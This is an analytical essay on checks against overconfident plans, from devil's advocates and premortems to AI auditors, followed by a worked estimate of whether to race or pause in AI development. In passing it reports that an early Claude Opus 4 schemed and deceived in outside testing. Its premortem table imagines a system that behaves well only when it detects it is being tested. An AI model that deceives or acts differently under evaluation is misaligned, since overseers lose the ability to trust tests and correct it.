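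A shareholder with an 80 percent chance of tripling a $100 stake and a 20 percent chance of losing it stands to gain $140 on average, however much a failure would harm other people. A global catastrophe would hurt him too, but selling his shares would hardly reduce that danger, so the danger gives him little reason to sell. Investors do fear lawsuits and scandals, and will press a company to avoid accidents that would cost it money.

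Some chief executives, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them. Other companies have tried to build in a check on their leaders. Anthropic, for example, created a trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI is an example of how such a check can fail. In November 2023 its board, which then controlled the company through a non-profit with no duty to investors, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and other investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

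## Devil's advocates, premortems and other ways to challenge a plan

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, but it could not keep him from returning. Milder checks leave the leader in charge but make sure someone tells him what could go wrong. Governments and companies have appointed critics, asked planners to imagine that their plan has failed, trained forecasters to be less certain and brought in outsiders. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on volunteers with little at stake, so the cases from government matter as much as the trials.

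### Critics who play a part

A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the favoured plan. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to look for anything discreditable about candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. In a typical modern version, a group settles on a plan, one member presents the best case against it, and the group answers the objections or changes the plan. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan.

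An assigned critic seems to be better than no critic. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on how groups decide in person and by computer, report that in past research a devil's advocate also worked better than unchallenged expert advice.

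The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that a real critic would be better still. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get. The experimenters had secretly written all the messages that each participant received. Nearly everyone favoured a low sum, but some participants learned that one member of their group wanted a high one. Those who took this for the member's real opinion went on to think about both sides, while those who knew that the experimenter had asked the member to take that position thought of more arguments for their own, although they had read the same words.

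Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then made a devil's advocate as much like a real dissenter as they could. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script, and afterwards the participants listed as many solutions as they could. When the accomplice was a devil's advocate, some participants did not know her real opinion, some knew she disagreed with her script, and some knew she agreed with it. What they knew made no difference, and none of the three versions led to more or better solutions. Participants did better only when she objected without having been assigned the role. Nemeth thinks this is because people cannot change the mind of someone who is playing a role, so they don't engage with her properly.

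These results don't contradict Schwenk's, because he mainly compared devil's advocates with no challenge at all. Nemeth also measured how many ideas people had, not whether they decided correctly, and she had doubted the method for years before she tested it. De Dreu and Weingart's review of team studies found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. That may be because struggling teams argue more, but the evidence that sincere dissent helps comes largely from short tasks among strangers.

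### George Ball and the Israeli review unit

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, opposed the war in Vietnam. He wrote a long memorandum against escalation in October 1964. In July 1965 he told President Johnson in person that the United States could not win, but Johnson sent more troops a week later.

James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the White House, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues had encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate, which let everyone feel they had heard the other side. Ball complained in his memoirs that he had meant every word, and that Johnson had used the label to hide a real disagreement from outsiders. In Nemeth's second experiment, the label was enough to cancel the benefit of a sincere objection. But the label alone can't explain Johnson's decision, since his other senior advisers favoured escalation and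 he feared the political damage of leaving Vietnam.

Israel's military intelligence service has a permanent unit for dissent. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, where the service had been confident that Egypt would not attack before it had better aircraft and missiles. After an official inquiry, the service set up the small review unit, whose officers write papers against the service's main conclusions and can send them straight to the head of intelligence.

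Fifty years later Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza. According to later Israeli press reports, the head of the review unit warned in September 2023 that Hamas might be heading for a confrontation, but the service did not change its view. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people. Sincere dissent had also failed in July, when, according to a New York Times report that November, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a mass-raid plan Israel had already obtained, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

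Suppose an intelligence service's main judgement is wrong 5 percent of the time. A unit whose job is to object will do so whether the judgement is right or wrong, so the chief learns nothing from the objection alone and has to weigh the arguments. Now suppose an ordinary analyst speaks up in 60 percent of cases where the judgement is wrong and 10 percent of cases where it is right. Her objection should raise his estimate of the chance of an error from 5 percent to 24 percent. She will still be wrong about three times in four, so a chief can ignore good analysts for years before it does any harm.

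### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is an exercise in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Collins's *The premortem* describes the version that the psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately lists every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until all of them have been recorded. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. Nobody has to oppose the group, as a devil's advocate does, because everyone is asked to find fault.

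Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. Collins points out that they counted the reasons people gave without assessing their quality. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might. A team that would have listed ten dangers might list thirteen, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra three are real.

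In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students went on to propose solutions, those who had done the premortem also regained the most confidence. Their renewed confidence is reasonable if the solutions would work, but a team could also use the exercise to talk itself back into its original optimism.

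Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose trial Collins describes, did assess quality. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Judges rated each risk for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both than brainstorming teams did. They also proposed better changes to the plan and were better at spotting the dangers that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. This is the best evidence that premortems find real problems, though it comes from one trial and one scenario.

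People don't always act on the problems they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that were spending a year making computer games. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found something similar in four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants who did premortems also blamed more of their imagined failures on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. All the participants worked alone on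 small tasks, so a team with a manager and a budget might respond better.

EFCOG, an association of contractors that run American government nuclear sites, reviewed 39 project premortems held at the Savannah River Site over almost eight years and rated the method very favourably for bringing out risks. But the contractors were judging their own practice, and finding a risk is easier than giving up a project because of it.

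### Training people to be less certain

Calibration training usually means asking people for probabilities, showing them how often they were right, and asking again. The officials Friedman studied for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* could take only one survey, so he gave 689 of them, chosen at random, a short text before they began. It explained that earlier classes had been far too sure and showed a graph of their errors. Another 643 officials did not receive the text.

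The officials took two minutes on average to read the text. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Even the trained officials did worse than if they had always answered 50 percent, which would have scored 0.250. About nine tenths of the improvement came from being less certain, which suggests that they had learned little besides caution.

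The officials' average answer moved from 28 points away from 50 percent to 23. If training had shrunk every estimate in proportion, an official who would have said 90 percent would say about 83. Statements that officials rated at 90 percent were true only 58 percent of the time, so the training would have removed about a fifth of the error. Friedman tested the officials right after they read the text, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

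The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that the effects of training can last. Its researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to an online course of about an hour that taught them, among other habits, to start from how often similar events had happened. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that forecasters who had taken the course scored 6 to 11 percent better than the others in each of four yearly tournaments. Friedman also cites a study in which intelligence analysts became more accurate after watching six training videos.

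Few governments do this. Friedman reports that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their own accuracy because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every class he surveyed said this kind of feedback was new to them. An AI company could collect the data easily, since its staff constantly guess how well the next model will do or whether it will pass a safety test, and learn the answer within months. Training could make them more careful about such guesses, though not about systems that don't exist yet.

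### Outside review and money in stages

Lin, who studied the railgun and other oversold weapons, recommends that programme managers invite independent technical reviews and attacks by red teams early and often. A red team tries to defeat a plan or system as an enemy would. He also wants managers to set "go" or "no-go" points based on how mature the technology is, and to release money in stages as a project proves itself. This limits the loss from a mistake even if nobody becomes less optimistic. Lin reports no trial of these measures and expects them only to moderate excessive optimism.

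Outside reviewers can make a judgement worse. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its evidence on Soviet forces. The organisers had picked people who already thought the agency was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Like the forecasters of the missile gap, Team B overestimated a rival while trying to correct what it saw as complacency. A government that wants to test a claim that an AI race can be won safely needs some reviewers who might conclude that the race is unnecessary and others who might conclude that it is going too slowly.

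Stages are harder to arrange in an AI race than in a weapons programme. A company could decide what it must show about security and control before it starts each training run. But companies order chips and build data centres years in advance, so they have already spent most of the money by the time a safety result arrives. Holding back a run then leaves expensive machines idle, and investors will notice the idle machines before they notice a safety risk.

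### Evaluators and auditors at AI companies

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Working inside a company should give evaluators more time and access. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for safety tests from months to days.

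Outside evaluators have already influenced at least one AI model. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025. It released a later version after further training and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice may not have been decisive, because Anthropic had also noticed the problem itself. Apollo also had no authority to delay the release.

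Nemeth's work gives some reason to prefer embedded evaluators to a company's own devil's advocate, since evaluators can sincerely hold their opinions. But they may become less independent if the company can choose them, pay them or end their access. Auditors can face a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year.

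At the end of September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company listed on an American exchange must publish audited accounts, so a financial auditor can seriously harm its business by refusing to approve them. An AI auditor who refuses to approve a model has no such power under a voluntary accord.

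Auditors also need a standard to audit against. An accountant can check whether a company has the cash it claims. An AI auditor can check whether a company tested and guarded its models as promised, but no agreed test shows that a very capable system will stay under control. A company could therefore pass an audit by following its own rules, even if those rules were too weak.

### Employees who mean it

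AI companies have plenty of sincere dissenters. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these cover illegal conduct and many of AI's dangers were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to punish critics and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

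Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 with a warning about extinction, could speak freely but could no longer argue from inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him and stayed at Anthropic, is closer to the dissenter in Nemeth's experiments, who keeps arguing and whose listeners know he is sincere. Nemeth says in an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a single challenger frees other people to disagree with a unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong. She also describes an investment firm that writes a long case against its own decisions. AI companies already publish arguments that their models are safe enough to release. They could ask employees who doubt this to write the opposing case, and publish both.

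Employees have sometimes changed a company's decision. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse the next year, and other companies took over the work. The same thing could happen on a larger scale in an AI race, where a company that held back for ethical reasons could lose its lead without slowing the race. Employees can also push the other way, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

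### Who could stop a project

Google's managers needed their engineers, but Johnson did not need Ball, and the Israeli colonel did not need the analyst. In most of these cases, the quality of the argument seems to have mattered less than whether the critic had something the decision-maker could not do without, such as labour, money or a signature. This pattern comes from a few well-known stories, though, and cases in which a colleague quietly talked someone out of a bad plan are less likely to be recorded.

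The timing of a challenge also matters. In 1954 the US Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, sent a team to assess what fighting in Indochina would require, as France was losing there. The team reported that the United States would need a very large army, and President Eisenhower stayed out. The report was only one reason, since Congress and Britain were also reluctant. But Eisenhower had not yet committed himself, whereas by July 1965 President Johnson already had tens of thousands of troops in Vietnam. Johnson and Tierney's Rubicon theory would predict that a warning has more effect before a leader commits to war.

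At AI companies, mainly the chief executive and the board can halt a project. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release over safety concerns. The decisions to slow down in 2026 mostly followed accidents or the companies' own tests. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it dropped a planned release, which is more than any devil's advocate or premortem described here is known to have achieved. The test result was hard to dispute and concerned a fault in a particular product, while a warning that the whole race is a mistake will always be easier to dispute.

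### A premortem of the safe-win claim

Suppose it is 2032 and a project to win an AI race safely, backed by an American government, has failed. Gandhi and colleagues found that people doing a premortem tend to blame things they can't control, so the last column of the table gives something the planners could have done about each failure before they started.

| Part of the claim | How it failed | What the planners could have done |
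|---|---|---|
| 1. We get there first | A Chinese company found a method that needed far fewer chips, so export controls did not hold it back | Asked a separate team to work out how China could win without the best chips |
| 2. The lead is decisive | The American system was far better, but China's nuclear submarines stayed hidden and its leaders refused every demand | Written down what the lead was supposed to make China do, and why China would do it |
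| 3. The lead lasts long enough to use | Spies copied the model within three months, while the armed forces needed two years to adopt it | Secured the model before training it, and started preparing the armed forces earlier |
| 4. The system stays under control | It behaved well whenever it could tell that it was being tested, and officials took the results as proof | Agreed in advance what evidence would be enough, and let someone outside the project judge it |
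| 5. Rivals do not stop us by sabotage or war | China expected the lead to become permanent and attacked the data centres before the system was ready | Offered China inspections and a share of the benefits while the two sides were still close |

A premortem assumes failure, so this one can't show how likely any of these failures is. It is more useful for finding precautions that conflict with each other. Foreign inspectors might make China less afraid of the project, but they could also help China steal the model. Waiting until an outside judge is satisfied about control uses up the lead, and preparing the armed forces early would give China more reason to attack. Planners who assigned each danger to a different department could easily miss these conflicts.

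The planners are least likely to foresee the fourth failure. They would have to decide before training began who could halt the project, when nobody yet had a finished system to defend.

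## A worked estimate of the discount

A premortem identifies ways a plan could fail, but not how likely they are. To estimate those odds, a forecaster can set aside the plan's details and look at how similar plans turned out, a method called reference class forecasting. Applying this method to the claim that an AI race can be won safely gives a rough size for the discount. The numbers are illustrations, not a forecast, and they show which assumptions matter most.

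### Forecasting from similar cases

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people making predictions rely mostly on what they know about the particular case, even when they know little, and neglect the record of similar cases. An editor predicting a novel's sales, for example, may rely on its plot and neglect how novels usually sell. They blamed this tendency for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Planners who add time for delays rarely add enough, because they stay close to their original estimate.

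Kahneman had seen this himself, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. He was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own estimate but hadn't taken them into account.

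Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into an official procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds how their results varied, and places the new project within that range. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Promoters of a railway had to add 40 percent to their budget if they accepted a 50 percent chance of overspending, and 57 percent if they accepted only a 20 percent chance. For roads, the additions were 15 and 32 percent.

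The first test was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament and calculated that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 percent chance. It thought even these figures were probably too low, because the official percentages for such additions assumed a plan at a later stage. Edinburgh opened one shortened line in 2014 for £776 million, more than twice the grant the Scottish government had set aside for the first two lines.

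Claims about AI races are a harder case. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable reference class is difficult to find for an unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

### Several imperfect classes

The same event can belong to many classes, and choosing one already involves a theory about what matters. *Multitudinous outside views*, a blog post by an experienced forecaster, considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Comparing him with other North Korean men, with his own family or with other dictators gives a different answer each time. The post suggests that experts would disagree about AI in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson might compare it with other technologies that people called game-changing, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky might compare it with the evolution of intelligence.

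Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the question to make cases easier to compare. The costs of developing two unrelated technologies have little in common, but we can compare the percentages by which each project ran over budget. Similarly, we have no past races to superintelligence to study, but we do have records of how often confident people were right.

| Class | How often they were right when 90 percent sure | Main weakness as a guide to AI races |
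|---|---|---|
| Security officials answering surveys | 57 percent | Quick answers to hard questions |
| States that started wars, 1815–1991 | 55 percent, if their leaders were 90 percent sure | Nobody recorded how sure they were |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | About 82 percent, estimated from their results at 80 and 95 percent | They had no project of their own to defend |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Close to 100 percent | Familiar subjects, and managers who checked the work |

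A simple average of the four classes is about 74 percent. Counting the officials and the warring states twice lowers it to 68, and counting the other two twice raises it to 79. Commenters on the blog post recommend giving more weight to classes that are relevant and robust, and less to those that largely repeat each other.

Some evidence supports using whole classes of past cases. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that doing so led to better private-equity decisions than relying on a few analogies the investor already knew. In their study of film revenues, a method that combined reference classes with case-by-case comparison beat standard statistical models. This is a reason not to rest the argument about AI on 1914 or the Manhattan Project alone, though there are far more films than technology races to learn from.

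Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a formula for combining an expert's estimate with the class average:

corrected estimate = average + *k* × (expert's estimate − average)

*k* runs from 0, when the expert's information predicts nothing, to 1, when it predicts perfectly. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and similar books sell 4,000 on average. If he picks the better seller of two books 80 percent of the time, *k* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 8,800.

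The formula is meant for quantities such as sales, so it is only a rough guide for probabilities. But it shows why one discount should not apply to every part of the safe-win claim. Suppose the class average is 55 percent and a company chief claims 90 percent for each part. He can see his rivals' products, so his judgement about who will reach superintelligence first might deserve a *k* of 0.8, which gives a corrected figure of 83 percent. Nobody has ever seen whether a lead in superintelligence is decisive, so that part might deserve a *k* of 0.2, which gives 62 percent.

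### Multiplying the five parts

| Chance of each part, given the earlier ones | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent |
| 75 percent, close to the average of the four classes | 24 percent |
| 57 percent, as in the survey of officials | 6 percent |

Anyone who is 90 percent sure of a safe win must therefore be about 98 percent sure of each part on average. But an election forecast illustrates why the 6 percent at the bottom of the table is too harsh.

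In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's view that Silver probably hadn't imagined how he would see Trump after Trump cleared the early hurdles. Clearing them would have been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than people thought in August, so Silver should have given him better odds at the later ones.

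Errors about an AI race may also share a cause. Suppose that half of the people who are 90 percent sure have sound judgement and are right 90 percent of the time, and the other half are right 24 percent of the time. Together they are right 57 percent of the time, like the officials. Someone who is right about getting there first is more likely to have sound judgement, so their chance of being right about the next part rises to 76 percent. If they keep being right, it rises to 86, 89 and 90 percent. Multiplying these five figures gives 30 percent, about five times the estimate in the table. Multiplying is valid in both cases, but using 57 percent throughout assumes that early successes are no evidence of sound judgement.

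Some links between the parts work the other way and could bring the total below 30 percent. A side that gets there first by neglecting safety is less likely to keep control, and a more decisive lead gives rivals more reason to attack. The number of parts also matters, because people hesitate to give any part a probability near 100 percent. Five parts at 90 percent each give a total of 59 percent, while ten give 35 percent, so a critic could make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough parts.

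### Racing or pausing

A poor chance of a safe win doesn't settle whether to race, because pausing can also go badly. The published models of AI races compare the two in more detail, but a simple version needs only four numbers:

- *w* is the chance of beating the rival if the race ends without a catastrophe.
- *q* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, such as loss of control.
- *r* is the chance that the rival will pause if we do.
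- *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with losing to the rival.

Count victory as 1, defeat as −1, a mutual pause as 0.6 and a catastrophe as −*C*. The 0.6 assumes that a pause is better than an even gamble on victory or defeat but worse than winning. The two choices are then worth:

- racing: (1 − *q*)(2*w* − 1) − *qC*
- pausing: 0.6*r* − (1 − *r*)

| Estimates | *w* | *r* | *q* | *C* | Racing | Pausing |
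|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Discounted | 57% | 57% | 15% | 5 | −0.63 | −0.09 |
| Discounted, with catastrophe no worse than defeat | 57% | 57% | 15% | 1 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Discounted, except for the rival's restraint | 57% | 90% | 15% | 1 | −0.03 | 0.44 |

The discount changes a confident government's best choice from racing to pausing. If the government thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than defeat, however, racing is still slightly better after the discount. The break-even value of *C* is about 1.4. Most people would put *C* far higher for human extinction, though someone who thinks life under a rival's rule would be hardly worth living might put it close to 1.

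In the bottom row, a critic of racing discounts the racers' confidence but not his own. Pausing looks much better, but only because he is still 90 percent sure that the rival will pause too. Leaders have often misjudged other governments' intentions, as Germany did in 1914 when it expected Britain to stay neutral. A fair comparison therefore has to discount confidence in a rival's restraint as well as confidence in victory.

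The same goes for confidence that a rival will race. If a government is 90 percent sure of that, *r* is 10 percent and pausing is worth −0.84, so racing is better even with the discounted *w* and *q* and a *C* of 5. If such predictions come true only 57 percent of the time, *r* is 43 percent and pausing is worth −0.31, so pausing is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Mateusz similarly distinguishes the claim that the United States could build a decisive AI from the claim that trying to is its best option once rivals have reacted, and supporters of racing need both to be true.

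Discounting *w* and *r* equally has little effect on the decision, because the two changes nearly cancel. Each percentage point off *w* lowers the value of racing by 0.017 to 0.019, and each point off *r* lowers the value of pausing by 0.016. With the confident estimates, the break-even *C* is 6.4. Raising *q* from 5 to 15 percent lowers it to 1.6, and discounting *w* and *r* as well lowers it only to 1.4. Most of the drop therefore comes from the higher estimated risk of catastrophe, and wars are a poor guide to that risk.

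The formula for pausing leaves out the chance that a rival racing alone would cause a catastrophe. If the rival ran the same 15 percent risk, the break-even *C* would rise from 1.4 to about 1.7. The formulas also treat every victory as decisive. Doubts about that reduce both the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing. If only 57 percent of victories are decisive, and the rest leave both sides as well off as a mutual pause would, the break-even *C* falls to about 0.7, even with the rival's risk included. Pausing would then be better even if a catastrophe were somewhat less bad than defeat.

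### Are the classes arbitrary?

Nobody can prove that four equally weighted classes are the right ones, and the choice of classes affects the chance of a safe win. If each of the five parts has a 68 percent chance, the chance of all five is 15 percent. At 79 percent each, it is 31 percent. But the choice of classes has little effect on whether to race or pause. With *q* at 10 percent, raising both *w* and *r* from 68 to 79 percent moves the break-even *C* only from 2.4 to 2.6. Disputing *q* would be a stronger criticism of the method, because with *w* and *r* at 74 percent, raising *q* from 5 to 15 percent lowers the break-even *C* from 5.4 to 1.5.

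### Speakers who have already corrected themselves

Some leaders may already allow for their own optimism before they speak, so a full discount would correct for it twice. Amodei, for example, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, which is not a very confident forecast of safety. Kahneman and Tversky's formula partly deals with this because it lowers moderate claims by less. With a class average of 55 percent and a *k* of 0.5, a claim of 90 percent falls by 17.5 points and a claim of 75 percent by 10.

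A speaker who wants a smaller discount than that should have to show a better record. Flyvbjerg would allow smaller additions to a budget only for managers with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues. Edinburgh's promoters had already allowed for optimism, but not by enough. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting a reference class forecast can reintroduce the original bias. An AI company could qualify for the exception by publishing predictions about its next models and safety tests and letting outsiders score them. Companies competing for money may not want to do this, since Flyvbjerg found that cities seeking railway funds had little reason to correct their forecasts unless all the other cities did too.

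### Overconfident forecasts of catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe can also be overconfident, and this is the most serious objection because the result depends so heavily on *q*. The 15 percent comes from Roussel and colleagues, who based it on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction was about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in one large survey put the chance of outcomes that bad at 10 percent or more. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so there is no record to check them against.

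The survey of security officials can't supply a correction either. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman advises that when people think something is unlikely, they should treat its chance as closer to 40 percent than to 10. That may be good advice for ordinary political questions, but applying it to every remote danger would make them all seem likely. The paper is more useful against people who are very sure of disaster. But even if a government cuts their *q* from 90 to 57 percent, in line with the officials' record, pausing is still much better than racing.

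Cutting *q* from 15 percent to 2 percent, with *w* and *r* at 57 percent, would raise the break-even *C* to about 11, so a government that thought catastrophe five times as bad as defeat should race. The absence of past AI catastrophes is weak evidence for a *q* that low, because, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes, forecasts based on precedent may miss outcomes outside it.

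Kahneman and Tversky accepted that their procedure would hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They wrote that anyone who wants to catch a few exceptional cases will wrongly identify many others as exceptional. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose *w* and *r* are 57 percent, *C* is 5, and the risk of catastrophe is either 15 percent or zero. A government loses 0.23 by pausing over a false alarm and 0.54 by racing into a real danger. It should therefore pause if it thinks the alarm is at least 30 percent likely to be justified, or at least 44 percent if a rival racing alone would run the same risk.
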